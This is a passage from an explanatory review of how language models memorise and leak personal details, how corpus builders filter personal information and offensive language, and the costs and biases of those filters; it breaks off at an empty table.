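When the prompt contained a name instead of the original passage, the models produced the right email address about 0.05% of the time and the right phone number less than 0.01% of the time. Four fifths of the correct addresses were at Gmail, and most were just the person's name. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in every case the prompt included an email address containing the digits.

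The researchers tested unprompted output by asking each model for lists of email addresses or phone numbers, 20,000 times for each language and type. About 0.3% of what the largest model produced was real, including 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. Some of the email addresses were general ones starting with "info" or "service". Some of the phone numbers may have matched by chance, since the English part of mC4 alone contains an estimated four billion phone numbers, counting repeats, and a random string in the right format will sometimes match one. A user also could not tell the real numbers from the invented ones.

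Filtering a corpus can protect personal information that a model could only have memorised, such as the email address heron52@gmail.com. But if a model can work out Orla Fenwick's email address from her name, removing the address from the corpus won't prevent that.

### Why the two results differ so much

The largest Pythia model in one study reproduced nearly 20% of email addresses, while the largest model tested by Luo and colleagues reproduced about 1%. Model size and prompt length can't explain the gap, because Luo and colleagues used the larger model and longer prompts, which should both have raised their figure. The test languages don't explain it either, since their largest model reproduced 21 of 2,000 addresses on the English passages alone, almost exactly its average for all 32 languages. However, a model trained on dozens of languages may retain less of each than Pythia, whose training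 data was mostly English.

Differences in data and sampling probably account for much of the gap. The Pile contains emails, code and forum posts, in which the same address can occur many times. Subramani and colleagues also sampled in a way that favoured repeated addresses. Luo and colleagues chose passages that mostly resemble contact details on a web page, and took at most 2,000 from each language. They also let the model generate only 15 tokens, which would have cut off some long addresses.

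None of this shows how many of Pythia's 42 correct addresses were memorised. Anyone with the 42 prompts could calculate the cue for each and run the same test on addresses not in the Pile. Until someone does, 20% is best read as an upper estimate for this model and this kind of prompt. The near-zero figure from Luo and colleagues shouldn't be applied to the Pile, because it comes from different models and a different corpus.

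There is also evidence that both methods can miss information a model has retained, so a failed completion doesn't prove that the model has retained nothing. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of prompting models after fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on a smaller dataset. Prompting with the original preceding text usually understated what the models could reproduce, and on one measure another method found more than ten times as many different items.

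### How many copies it takes

Experiments that insert invented people into a corpus avoid most of these difficulties, since the researchers know exactly what personal information about them the training data contains and how often it appears. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They added invented biographies, each giving details such as a birthplace, university, birthday, email address and a long random identifier. They chose at random whether each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences in what the models memorised must come from the number of copies.

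When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion training tokens, the larger model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. The difference was clearest for the random identifier, which nobody could guess. The models could generate it after the full text of the biography, so they had memorised it, but after the name alone they produced a general statement about the person instead.

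Wei and colleagues also tested whether they could tell from the model's predictions alone which biographies had been in the training data. In the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple test ranked a biography that appeared once in the corpus above an unused one 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure rose to 65% with four copies, 90% with 16 and 100% with 64. For real email addresses, Luo and colleagues got only 50 to 60%, as expected if most of the addresses were rare in the corpus. With results this weak, people usually can't find out whether their details were in a corpus by testing the model.

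Mireshghallah and Li argue on similar grounds that people overrate the danger of models repeating their pretraining data, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. They consider fine-tuning riskier because it goes over a small dataset several times. The Hubble results support them on details that occur once, but many details on the web are repeated. Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and software keys in a Common Crawl archive from December 2024, and 63% of these were on more than one page. Forum signatures also survive deduplication, so a phone number in one may occur hundreds of times.

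Models associate personal details with a name more easily when the training text words those details in different ways. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model was better at answering from the name alone when trained on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, at least for people with many versions. Someone whose illness comes up in several conversations may therefore be more exposed than someone whose single post has been copied many times.

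Models can also link usernames to what people write. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations under random usernames into the training data, then gave the trained model a description of each speaker that had not been in that data. At best, it picked the right username from ten candidates 34% of the time, for conversations repeated 64 times. It did little better than chance when choosing a description to match a username.

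Models memorised text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion, and Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 in the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. However, larger models memorise from fewer copies, so the number for a large model could be well below that. Dilution also works only if the added text does not contain the same details, and crawling more of the web will often add further copies.

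They also recommend placing sensitive text early in training. When they inserted it only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten it. Text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread over the whole run. A builder who can identify sensitive text well enough to move it could usually remove it instead, so this approach is most useful for whole sources, such as a forum archive.

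Another insertion study, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), combines many experiments in a single pretraining run, so each test takes much less compute. One experiment adds invented conversations 1, 4 or 16 times. *LACUNA* (2026) continues training existing models on 1.4 billion tokens of text about 1,200 invented people, mixed with 4.3 billion tokens from an ordinary corpus. The text about invented people includes questions and answers because these help a model connect facts about the same person. This is a good way to create memorised data for testing deletion methods, but nearly a quarter of the mixture concerns invented people, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model memorises someone from an ordinary web page.

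### How other people's data changes the result

Whether a model reproduces someone's email address can depend on which other people's addresses are in the training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on encyclopaedia text to which they had added email addresses from the Enron archive, each appearing once. They then gave the models 25,000 short prompts from Common Crawl and searched the output for the added addresses. The prompts had nothing to do with the people, so the test is closer to unprompted output than to completion.

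A model might not produce an address soon after training on it, but then produce it after further training on other people's addresses. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of what they extracted. It usually happened when the later text contained parts of the same name. They found 177 such addresses. When they repeated the relevant stretch of training without the overlapping text, only ten still appeared. This weakens the advice to place sensitive text early in training, because later training can lead the model to produce some of it.

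A model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, while a model trained on all of them produced 283. Adding addresses also made models produce more of the ones already in the training data. Among the tenth that every model had seen, the model trained on the full set produced over seven times as many as the model trained on that tenth alone. These figures come from sampling each token from the 40 most probable. With greedy decoding, the total increased less steeply.

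When the researchers deleted all the addresses they had extracted and retrained the model from the same starting point, it produced others. They had to repeat this several times before the same prompts produced no more. The new addresses had been close to being extractable from the beginning, since they were already more predictable to the original model than addresses that never appeared. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed more new ones than retraining on unchanged data did.

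For a corpus builder, these findings favour filtering out a whole category of personal information over deleting individual addresses when people complain. In the experiment that varied the number of addresses, halving it cut extraction by four fifths, so filtering also helped people whose addresses remained. Deleting only one person's address can leave someone else's more exposed.

The effects may be weaker in pretraining, where personal details make up a much smaller share of the text. Guessing may also explain some of the effects. Many Enron addresses combine a first name and a surname in the same way, so a model that has seen more of them will be better at constructing others. Borkar and colleagues checked that the original models did not already produce the addresses, but the models could still have guessed them after fine-tuning. A comparison with Enron addresses left out of the training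 data, like the one Luo and colleagues made for mC4, would show how much of the increase comes from guessing.

### Chatbots that people use now

Nobody outside the companies can calculate comparable rates for ChatGPT or Gemini, because that requires a list of personal details known to be in the training data. The models in the experiments are also much smaller than today's leading ones. Larger models memorise more from the same number of copies of a passage, but developers train them on far more text, so researchers can't simply scale up the results.

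Outsiders can still ask a chatbot about named people. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, audited eight models this way, including GPT-4o, and built a tool that lets people test their own names. A model can infer a correct answer from the name alone. Even the Hubble models not trained on the invented biographies could often give the right nationality for a name. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models have difficulty reconstructing unique details about people who rarely appear in the training data, and may generate false ones.

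Chatbots sometimes give out private phone numbers. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. Gemini and ChatGPT had both given his number as the contact. Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review, in a report reprinted in Slovenian as Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, described a Reddit user who got calls for about a month from strangers who wanted a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, apparently because Google's AI had sent them.

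These cases show harm, but they don't show that a model memorised anything. It is still unclear where the engineer's number came from. The chatbot may have memorised it, found it on a live page during a web search, or invented digits that happened to match it. Filtering the training corpus would help only if the chatbot had memorised the number. The developers are best placed to find out, by searching their training data for the number and asking the model the same question with web search turned off.

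## Removing personal information

A builder who wants to remove personal information from a corpus has to choose which items to look for, which software to use, and what to do with each match. Cost determines most of these choices, so builders mostly look for email addresses and a few other items with a fixed format. They leave in names and life stories, which often reveal more.

### Which items to target

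Until a few years ago, many corpus builders did not filter out personal information. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) compared the filters used for five well-known corpora and models, including C4, GPT-3 and the Pile, and found no step for sensitive personal information in any.

More recent builders tend to look for a few types of personal information. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) searched an open English corpus of three trillion tokens for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model from Swiss public institutions, lists email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, but not phone numbers. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) removed email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys (long passwords that let a program use an online service) from computer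 code used for training. They left names, usernames and ordinary passwords for later work.

These lists reflect what is easy to find more than what is most harmful. Courts have made similar choices for much longer, and they chose differently. Henderson and colleagues surveyed what courts and agencies in the United States, Germany, China and Canada hide before releasing documents. Nearly all of them protect children's names, and none normally publishes bank account numbers, dates of birth or identity numbers. Of these, only bank account numbers appear on any of the three builders' lists. Dates of birth are hard to separate from other dates by pattern matching, but US social security numbers have a regular format, so a builder could easily add them.

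Other filters remove personal information only by accident. The web filters that *Olmo 3* lists check for banned words in a page's address, unusual length, too few letters and digits, repetition, and languages other than English. They cut 252.6 billion pages to 38.7 billion, and the discarded pages must have contained a great many phone numbers. But none of these filters is designed to detect personal information, so removing it from the remaining pages would require a separate step.

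Builders can also overstate their filtering. The pipeline for the original Swiss model, Apertus, replaced three kinds of string, and only outside code and mathematics. But Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the model's successor, that this pipeline "removed personally identifiable information".

### Which detector is affordable

Soldaini and colleagues judged Presidio impractical for a corpus of Dolma's size, so they used regular expressions, which are somewhat less accurate but faster. Filters of this kind take little computing time. When the team reproduced C4's filters with its own software, they took 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, a single large server could process the 200 terabytes of raw text behind Dolma in about five days.

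A large language model could find much more, but at a far higher price. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They found that having a language model classify every document would cost $3.42 per thousand, even though the model saw only the first 400 characters of each. At that rate, classifying the 39.1 billion documents in CuraWeb would cost about $134 million. The tokens alone, without the overhead of the tool they used, would cost about $18 million, and reading whole documents would cost several times more. Checking a single sensitive source is much more affordable. At the same $3.42 rate, a builder could check a million posts from a health forum for about $3,400.

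Ben Allal and colleagues tested how much personal information a filter that needs little computing power finds. They collected 4,000 code files in 11 programming languages and used detection software to choose 400 that probably contained personal information. Twelve volunteers then marked any personal information by hand.

| Item | Number in the 400 files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | Above 90% | Above 90% |
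| IP addresses | 99 | Above 80% | Above 80% |
| Secret keys | 34 | Almost 80% | Slightly above 50% |

The recall figures are probably too high. The team chose the files with the same sort of software it was testing, so a file whose only email address had an unusual form was unlikely to be among the 400. After the volunteers had finished, the team also ran its early detectors over the files and corrected the volunteers' answers. That would have added items that the software found and the volunteers missed, but not items that both missed.

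The test included only 34 secret keys, so the recall for keys has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Recall was hard to raise. When the researchers added detectors, they found more keys but also got more false positives, because code contains many other random-looking strings.

### Masking, substitution and dropping the page

Once the software has found an item, the mildest treatment is masking. The *Apertus* pipeline replaces each email address with a marker that shows only that an email address was there. A model can still learn that a contact address tends to follow the words "write to me at", and auditors can count the markers afterwards. The main drawback is that a model trained on many markers may produce them in its output.

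Substitution avoids this by replacing the real item with a fake one. Ben Allal and colleagues replaced each email address with five random characters followed by "@example.com", and each IP address with one of five randomly generated ones. The fakes have the right form, which is useful for a model meant to write working code. But a reader can't tell a fake IP address from a real one, so substitution makes the filter harder to audit. A randomly generated IP address may also belong to somebody's machine.

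The builder can also drop the whole document. For web pages, Soldaini and colleagues used software that masks the hits on a page with five or fewer and deletes any page with six or more. They reasoned that a page with many phone numbers and email addresses is likely to disclose other kinds of personal information. A club's membership list, for example, may give each member's name, home address and telephone number. Masking would remove the telephone numbers but leave the names and addresses.

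The reasoning is good, but the number of hits is a crude measure of risk. A long forum thread can reach six hits because six people signed their messages, while a short post with one woman's phone number and an account of her divorce has only one. The rule doesn't adjust for length, although the team evidently thought length mattered. It deleted every Reddit post with even one hit because the posts are short. It was even stricter with code, deleting any file in which it found a secret key, whereas Ben Allal and colleagues removed only the key.

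Masking personal information gives less protection when the corpus also records the web address of each page. Dolma does this, so anyone who wants a masked phone number can find it on the original page, if the page still exists. Masking still makes it harder to collect numbers in bulk, since a spammer would have to visit all the pages again. It helps most when the original page has disappeared.

### Ten million documents

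In the Slovak audit of an ordinary web corpus, Šuppa and colleagues found placeholders left by masking in 3.74% of the documents they sampled, and an email address that had survived the filter in 0.009%. The sample was apparently large, since one of the audit's AI agents counted 76,133 documents with placeholders, which is 3.74% of the 2,034,894 documents whose text the agents could search.

In a corpus of ten million such documents, the filter would change about 374,000 and leave an address in about 900, a success rate of 99.8% among documents that had an address to remove. The true rate is probably a little lower, because the researchers presumably also used pattern matching to find the remaining addresses. Both the filter and the check would miss an address written as "jana (at) firma (dot) sk". In a corpus the size of CuraWeb, the 0.009% of documents that still contain an address would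 amount to about 3.5 million.

Dahir (2026) reports that about 7.9% of the 819,322 documents in *SomaliWeb v1*, a Somali corpus built without a filter for personal information, contain at least one string that looks like an email address. The documents come from two existing web collections and the Somali Wikipedia. The table scales the figures for three corpora to ten million documents each.

| Corpus | Documents masked | Documents dropped | Documents that still have an email address |
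|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak FineWeb2 | 374,000 | Not reported | 900 |
| SomaliWeb v1 | 0 | 0 | 790,000 |
| Dolma, web pages | 2,000 | 100 | Not reported |

The Somali corpus has nearly 900 times as many documents with an email address as the Slovak one. Filtering accounts for almost all of the difference, because before filtering the Slovak documents would have contained addresses about half as often as the Somali ones. Dahir points out that Presidio does not cover Somali and tells anyone building a consumer product to filter the corpus further. The missing language support is a good reason for leaving in Somali names, but not for leaving in email addresses, which have the same format in every language. Dahir ran the whole pipeline in about an hour on a laptop, so searching for email addresses would have been feasible.

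#### Dolma's low figure

Dolma's numbers are hard to believe next to the other two. Soldaini and colleagues report that 0.02% of the web pages had one to five hits and 0.001% had six or more. They searched for phone numbers and IP addresses as well as email addresses, so they should have found more than the Slovak filter did, but they masked a share of documents nearly 190 times smaller.

They don't explain the difference. Two earlier steps in their pipeline may have removed many contact details before the search. The first removed paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and menus. The second removed paragraphs that don't end in a punctuation mark, which would include a line containing only a phone number.

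The punctuation rule can't be the main cause, because Dolma's builders borrowed it from C4, where Elazar and colleagues still counted about 50 email addresses per million tokens. Dolma's web pages average about 660 tokens each, so if 0.02% of them had five items each, the filter would have masked about 1.5 items per million tokens, less than a thirtieth of the C4 email count. The removal of repeated paragraphs could explain part of this gap. The 0.02% figure could also be a fraction misprinted as a percentage, since 2% would be in line with other corpora, but nothing in the paper confirms this. Until the figure is explained, it isn't a reliable guide to how many pages such a filter will change.

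### What pattern filters leave behind

Suppose a man writes on a local forum that Callum, the only dentist in the valley, has gone into a clinic for his drinking, and that patients should ring Callum's brother, whose number he includes. A pattern filter would mask the number but leave Callum's name, his drinking problem and his stay in the clinic. Readers could identify him even without his name, because he is the only dentist in the valley.

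People describe illnesses, debts and affairs in ordinary words that also appear in novels and medical advice, so no pattern can pick them out. A model that recognises names could mask "Callum" but would leave identifying descriptions such as "the only dentist in the valley". It would also mask the names of ministers and footballers, unless the builder gave it some way to tell them from private individuals.

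Subramani and colleagues recommend that builders "aggressively" filter and anonymise their training data. But running the researchers' detectors over the forum would help the brother and do almost nothing for the dentist.

The remaining option is to exclude whole sources. According to Soldaini and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, excluded websites known to hold large amounts of personal information, though they did not disclose which ones. Excluding sources can remove even information that no software can recognise, as long as the builder knows where it is concentrated. A builder could leave out a forum for people with a particular illness without having to judge each post, but would also lose the forum's harmless advice. This approach would not help the dentist, whose story is on a general forum among posts about parking.

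### Learning the rules from courts

Henderson and colleagues suggest that corpus builders could learn when to hide a name by studying how courts decide. They collected the Pile of Law, about 256 gigabytes of legal and government documents from 35 sources. The documents reflect many decisions about privacy, because officials published some with full names and others with initials or a pseudonym.

Rules for protecting personal information in legal records vary by country and circumstance. American courts normally name the people in a lawsuit, but usually let someone who alleges a sexual assault use a pseudonym. German courts remove all identifying details from their judgments. Canada lets people seal most criminal records after a period of good behaviour. Henderson and colleagues advise model builders to treat the American rules as a minimum, because they seem to favour openness the most, and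 to look to a stricter country's rules if its values are closer to their own.

American federal courts forbid people to publicly file a document that reveals a date of birth, even if the date is already public elsewhere. The courts therefore treat a further copy as worth preventing, which bears directly on the argument that public material needs no filtering. A builder could fairly answer that the rule binds people who file court papers and doesn't stop anyone else from repeating the date.

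#### Testing the idea on immigration cases

The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews decisions by American immigration judges, names the applicants in some of its published cases and uses initials in others. Henderson and colleagues split the cases into paragraphs, hid the words that referred to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict whether the board had used a name or initials. The model scored about 80% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. If both were 80%, the model would miss one in five of the people who needed a pseudonym, and one in five of the pseudonyms it recommended would be unnecessary.

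The researchers then tested what the model had learned by adding a sentence to short biographies from another dataset, saying for example that the person was seeking asylum or had committed a crime. The model became more likely to recommend a pseudonym when the sentence said the person had sought asylum or suffered torture, and less likely when it said they had committed an offence. This matches federal regulations, which restrict disclosure in asylum and torture cases and allow it in criminal proceedings. In a separate analysis, the researchers listed the words most closely associated with pseudonyms in the board's decisions. Many concerned asylum, immigration status or mental competence, but many others were general legal terms, which suggests that the list partly reflects something other than privacy.

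Another test used about 500 paragraphs in which courts had called someone "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". A model trained on the Pile of Law was better than a standard one at recognising that these paragraphs called for a pseudonym. It was also slightly biased towards "Jane Doe" in general, but it still did better after the researchers allowed for that.

These results show that a model can learn part of a privacy rule from examples, which pattern matching cannot do. Using the method on the web would be much harder. Immigration decisions are formal documents on a narrow range of subjects, and an official has already made a privacy decision about each one. Nobody has done this for forum posts, so the builder would have to apply rules from court cases to people who never went to court. The biographies show only that the model responds in the right direction to an added sentence, not how often it would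 be right about a real web page.

Existing tools have the same difficulty outside the setting they were made for. Henderson and colleagues took software designed to remove personal details from medical records and ran it on decisions about veterans' benefits and about compensation for injured federal workers. It flagged something in almost every decision, mostly dates and the names of hospitals. The two agencies also differ in how often they name doctors, who were named in about 26% of the compensation decisions and 0.36% of the veterans' decisions. Henderson and colleagues connect this with fraud by doctors, which is more common in workers' compensation and gives the public a reason to know who they are. A single rule about doctors' names would be wrong for one of the agencies.

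#### Why the Pile of Law is mostly unfiltered

Henderson and colleagues checked their own collection for social security numbers with Presidio but otherwise left it almost unchanged. They argue that courts and agencies had already weighed privacy against openness, and that some of these sources ask anyone who reproduces their documents to keep them accurate. An imperfect filter would introduce errors. In their example, masking the names in a sentence that begins "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote" would hide both the judge and the case, which ended racial segregation in American state schools. They also wanted others to be able to learn privacy rules from the documents, which requires the names.

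This defence is much stronger than the usual argument that the information was already public, because an official had considered the privacy of the people involved, or at least applied a rule written with it in mind. It doesn't apply to a web crawl, because nobody weighed the dentist's interests before the post about his drinking went up.

### What filtering costs

A filter damages a corpus when it masks text that is not personal. Masking everything in the Pile that Subramani and colleagues' detector flagged as a US or Canadian phone number would also have removed about a million harmless numbers. A page about washing machine spare parts could lose the ten-digit part numbers that make it useful, and six such numbers would be enough to delete the whole page under Dolma's rule.

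Code is especially vulnerable, since a single wrong replacement can break a program. Ben Allal and colleagues added several exceptions to reduce the damage:

- They ignored IP addresses made of four single digits, such as 1.2.3.4, because these were mostly version numbers, unless "dns" or "server" appeared nearby.
- They left alone addresses that work only inside a private network, and those of well-known public servers, because neither is sensitive.
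- They ignored possible keys near words such as "md5", which suggest a hash, and removed no keys at all from files that mention hashes in more than 2% of their lines.

Each exception for version numbers or hashes also lets some real personal information through. The *Apertus* developers avoided this problem by not removing personal information from code and mathematics, where false hits are so common. Developers who do the same may leave a good deal of personal information in their data. Ben Allal and colleagues' filter flagged items in about 8% of Python files, 6% of Java files and 4% of JavaScript files. Most of these files had only one hit, but one Python file in a thousand had 135 or more. Some of the files with the most hits were lists of email addresses, and others contained long encoded strings that the software had mistaken for a series of keys.

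Removing names would harm a model more than removing numbers, because a model needs names to learn who did what. If a builder masked every name in a biography of Marie Curie, the model would learn that somebody discovered radium, but not who. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of this effect. It tested finished models on text stripped of personal details. Performance generally fell, most of all for the stronger models, and it collapsed on a test that requires finding facts in supplied documents. Telling the model that the text was anonymised did not help. Answers consistently improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, perhaps because the names had prompted false associations.

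Those models had already learned about the people during training, and the researchers removed the names only from their questions. The results therefore don't show what a model would lose if it had never seen the names.

The most direct evidence about training data comes from Dolma. Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and found no difference in performance between masking personal information and removing it. They say this is expected when so few documents change. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models, or about a corpus like the Slovak one, where the filter changed many more documents.

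Still, masking email addresses is unlikely to do much harm even there. The Slovak documents average 438 words. If each affected document contained two addresses, masking would alter about one word in 6,000 across the corpus. Dropping those documents instead would remove 3.7% of the corpus's pages, probably including many forum threads and club notices.

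## Removing offensive language

A filter can mask a telephone number and keep the rest of the post, but an insult is often the point of a post. Builders who want less abuse in a corpus therefore remove whole captions, pages or websites, so each mistake discards more text. They can take text only from chosen sources, drop every document that contains a word on a list, or drop every document that a classifier scores above a threshold.

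Dataset builders filter offensive language for two reasons. Some want a model that doesn't produce abuse, while others want a dataset that people can open without coming across any. A filter that works well for one purpose can work badly for the other.

### Choosing sources

Desai, Kaul and colleagues (2021) collected 12 million captioned photographs from Reddit for *RedCaps*, and avoided offensive content mainly through their choice of sources. They picked 350 forums by hand, mostly about animals, plants, food, scenery and hobbies. They left out forums that Reddit had banned, restricted or marked as unsuitable for work, and forums that exist to share pictures of people. Within the chosen forums, they skipped any post that its author or a moderator had marked as unsuitable. A person can make such choices better than a simple program, which might reject forums like r/cityporn and r/foodporn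 because of their names. These forums are full of harmless photographs, and Reddit users add "porn" to a word as a joke about attractive pictures.

The researchers then removed about 24,000 posts whose captions contained any of some 400 offensive words and phrases. They also removed all 87,000 pictures flagged by a detector for pornographic images. When they looked at 5,000 of the flagged pictures, they found that only 65 were pornographic and most of the others were harmless pictures in pink and beige. At that rate, they removed about 1,100 pictures that were pornographic and nearly 86,000 that were not.

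Finally, they looked at 50,000 random pictures from the finished dataset and found one that showed nudity, which scales up to about 240 in the whole collection. Because this estimate rests on a single picture, the real number could be anywhere from about six to 1,300. Even at the top of that range, fewer than one in 5,000 pictures would have been pornographic before the detector ran, whereas about one in 50 pages on the open web is sexually explicit. The choice of forums and the work of their moderators had evidently done most of the filtering already, and the detector's flags were so often wrong because few pornographic pictures remained.

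This method typically discards harmless text along with the rest of a rejected source. Desai and colleagues excluded many forums on politics, religion and science, including all their polite posts. The choice of site also affects who is represented. According to figures they cite, 69% of Reddit's users are men and 58% are aged 18 to 29, compared with 49% and 22% of American adults.

A general web crawl has too many sources to pick by hand, so builders of text corpora mostly block websites known to be harmful. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes these blocklists as an efficient first safeguard but warns that they can accidentally exclude a large amount of data.

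Abuse in text can also come from sources that few people would think to block. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained language models on the Pile, leaving out one category of source each time. Leaving out chat logs, emails, subtitles and forum comments, about 1% of the text, barely changed how much toxic text the model produced, although most of these forums were technical ones where people rarely abuse each other. Leaving out books, about 7% of the text, reduced toxic output by 6%, the largest reduction from any category. Novels contain a lot of swearing and sex, but also some of the best writing in the Pile, and the model trained without books did 2.7% worse at answering questions.

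### Word lists

The 400-term list that Desai and colleagues used began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It became influential when the builders of C4, the filtered Common Crawl corpus, used it to delete every page that contained any of its words. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provides the main early evidence of what the word list removed, by comparing C4 with a version made without it. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that stayed, as one would expect when a single listed word is enough to delete a page.

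Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Some of the remaining 69% may have been abusive without being about sex, but the list had clearly removed a great deal of ordinary writing.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of deleted pages containing the words "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these harmless pages were about same-sex marriage, and the list may have caught them simply because of the word "sex". However, the sample was only 50 pages, and most of them were offensive or sexual.

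The best-known result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a language model trained on 60 million tweets together with census data on where the users lived.

| Variety of English | Share the word list removed | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
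| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The word list removed African American English at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned English, but it was not the main reason C4 contains so little of it. If the 0.07% that remained was 58% of the original amount, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the list. A builder who wants more of it would have to find other sources as well as drop the list. The tool that estimated each page's dialect was trained on tweets, so its results are less certain for web pages. It did not estimate the author's race.

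Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists on web corpora, because people can express hatred without using any listed word and because how offensive a word is depends on who says it to whom. A slur that members of a group have reclaimed means something different when an outsider shouts it. Desai and colleagues knew about this problem but used a word list anyway, reasoning that their dataset was not meant to describe people. That is a fair defence for captions of birds and cakes, but it would be a poor one for a corpus from which a model learns how people talk.

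### Classifier thresholds

A classifier can take context into account, but the builder has to choose the score above which to remove text. The documentation for Google's Perspective recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. When Longpre and colleagues applied Perspective to a version of C4 made without the word list, a threshold of 0.9 removed 5% of the text, 0.5 removed 24% and 0.3 removed 39%. Mendu and colleagues judged only about 4% of Common Crawl pages to be toxic, so by their standard the great majority of what the lowest threshold removes must be harmless.

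Much offensive text is also good writing. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as the average document in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. These documents also scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity scores. A novel with one violent chapter can easily score above a toxicity threshold designed for short comments.

Classifiers also misjudge harmless text about bodies or injuries. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl. One sentence described examining a wart by scraping off a little of the rough skin. The toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged it, but two word lists and a second classifier did not.

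### What newer corpora do

Developers of early language models filtered training data for toxicity less often than for quality. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models, from BERT to the first LLaMA, and record a toxicity filter for only four of them. Six of the 17, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, used a quality classifier but no toxicity filter.

Newer projects, including Dolma and JoyAI-LLM Flash, tend to use classifiers, alone or with other methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content during pretraining, followed by separate safety training. Word lists are still used for narrower tasks, such as Olmo 3's check for banned words in web addresses.

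Classifiers have not solved over-removal. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they described. The filters reduced the amount of harmful text, but they also reduced the representation of groups that face discrimination. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora.

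The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues compares the old C4 word list with newer filters. Among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters flag mentions of these groups too often.

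The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they leave out every sentence that no filter flagged. If the C4 list accounts for a larger share of the flagged sentences about transgender people, it may be flagging more of them, or the other three filters may be flagging fewer. The researchers would need to report the flagged share of all sentences about each group to separate these explanations. The result fits the earlier findings on C4, but it doesn't measure how much text about transgender people filtering removes from a corpus.

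Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, since the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, not just judge whether it was toxic, so they might have kept a sentence they agreed was crude.

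### The case against filtering for the model's sake

Some dataset builders doubt that filtering is necessary, which makes all these errors harder to justify. Gao and colleagues, who built the Pile, considered it unproductive to address a model's offensive output through its training data. They wanted models that could read hateful text without adopting its views, and thought such a model could use its knowledge of abuse "to better understand what not to do".

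The argument against filtering offensive language implies two testable predictions. A model trained on unfiltered text should recognise abuse better than one trained on filtered text, and its developers should be able to stop it from producing abuse at least as easily.

### Training with less toxic text

Longpre and colleagues tested the first prediction. They filtered C4 and the Pile at several thresholds and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. To measure toxic output, they gave the models prompts about gender, race and religion, along with excerpts from web pages, and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful and harmless text and tested it on new examples. The table shows the C4 results as percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

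| Text removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
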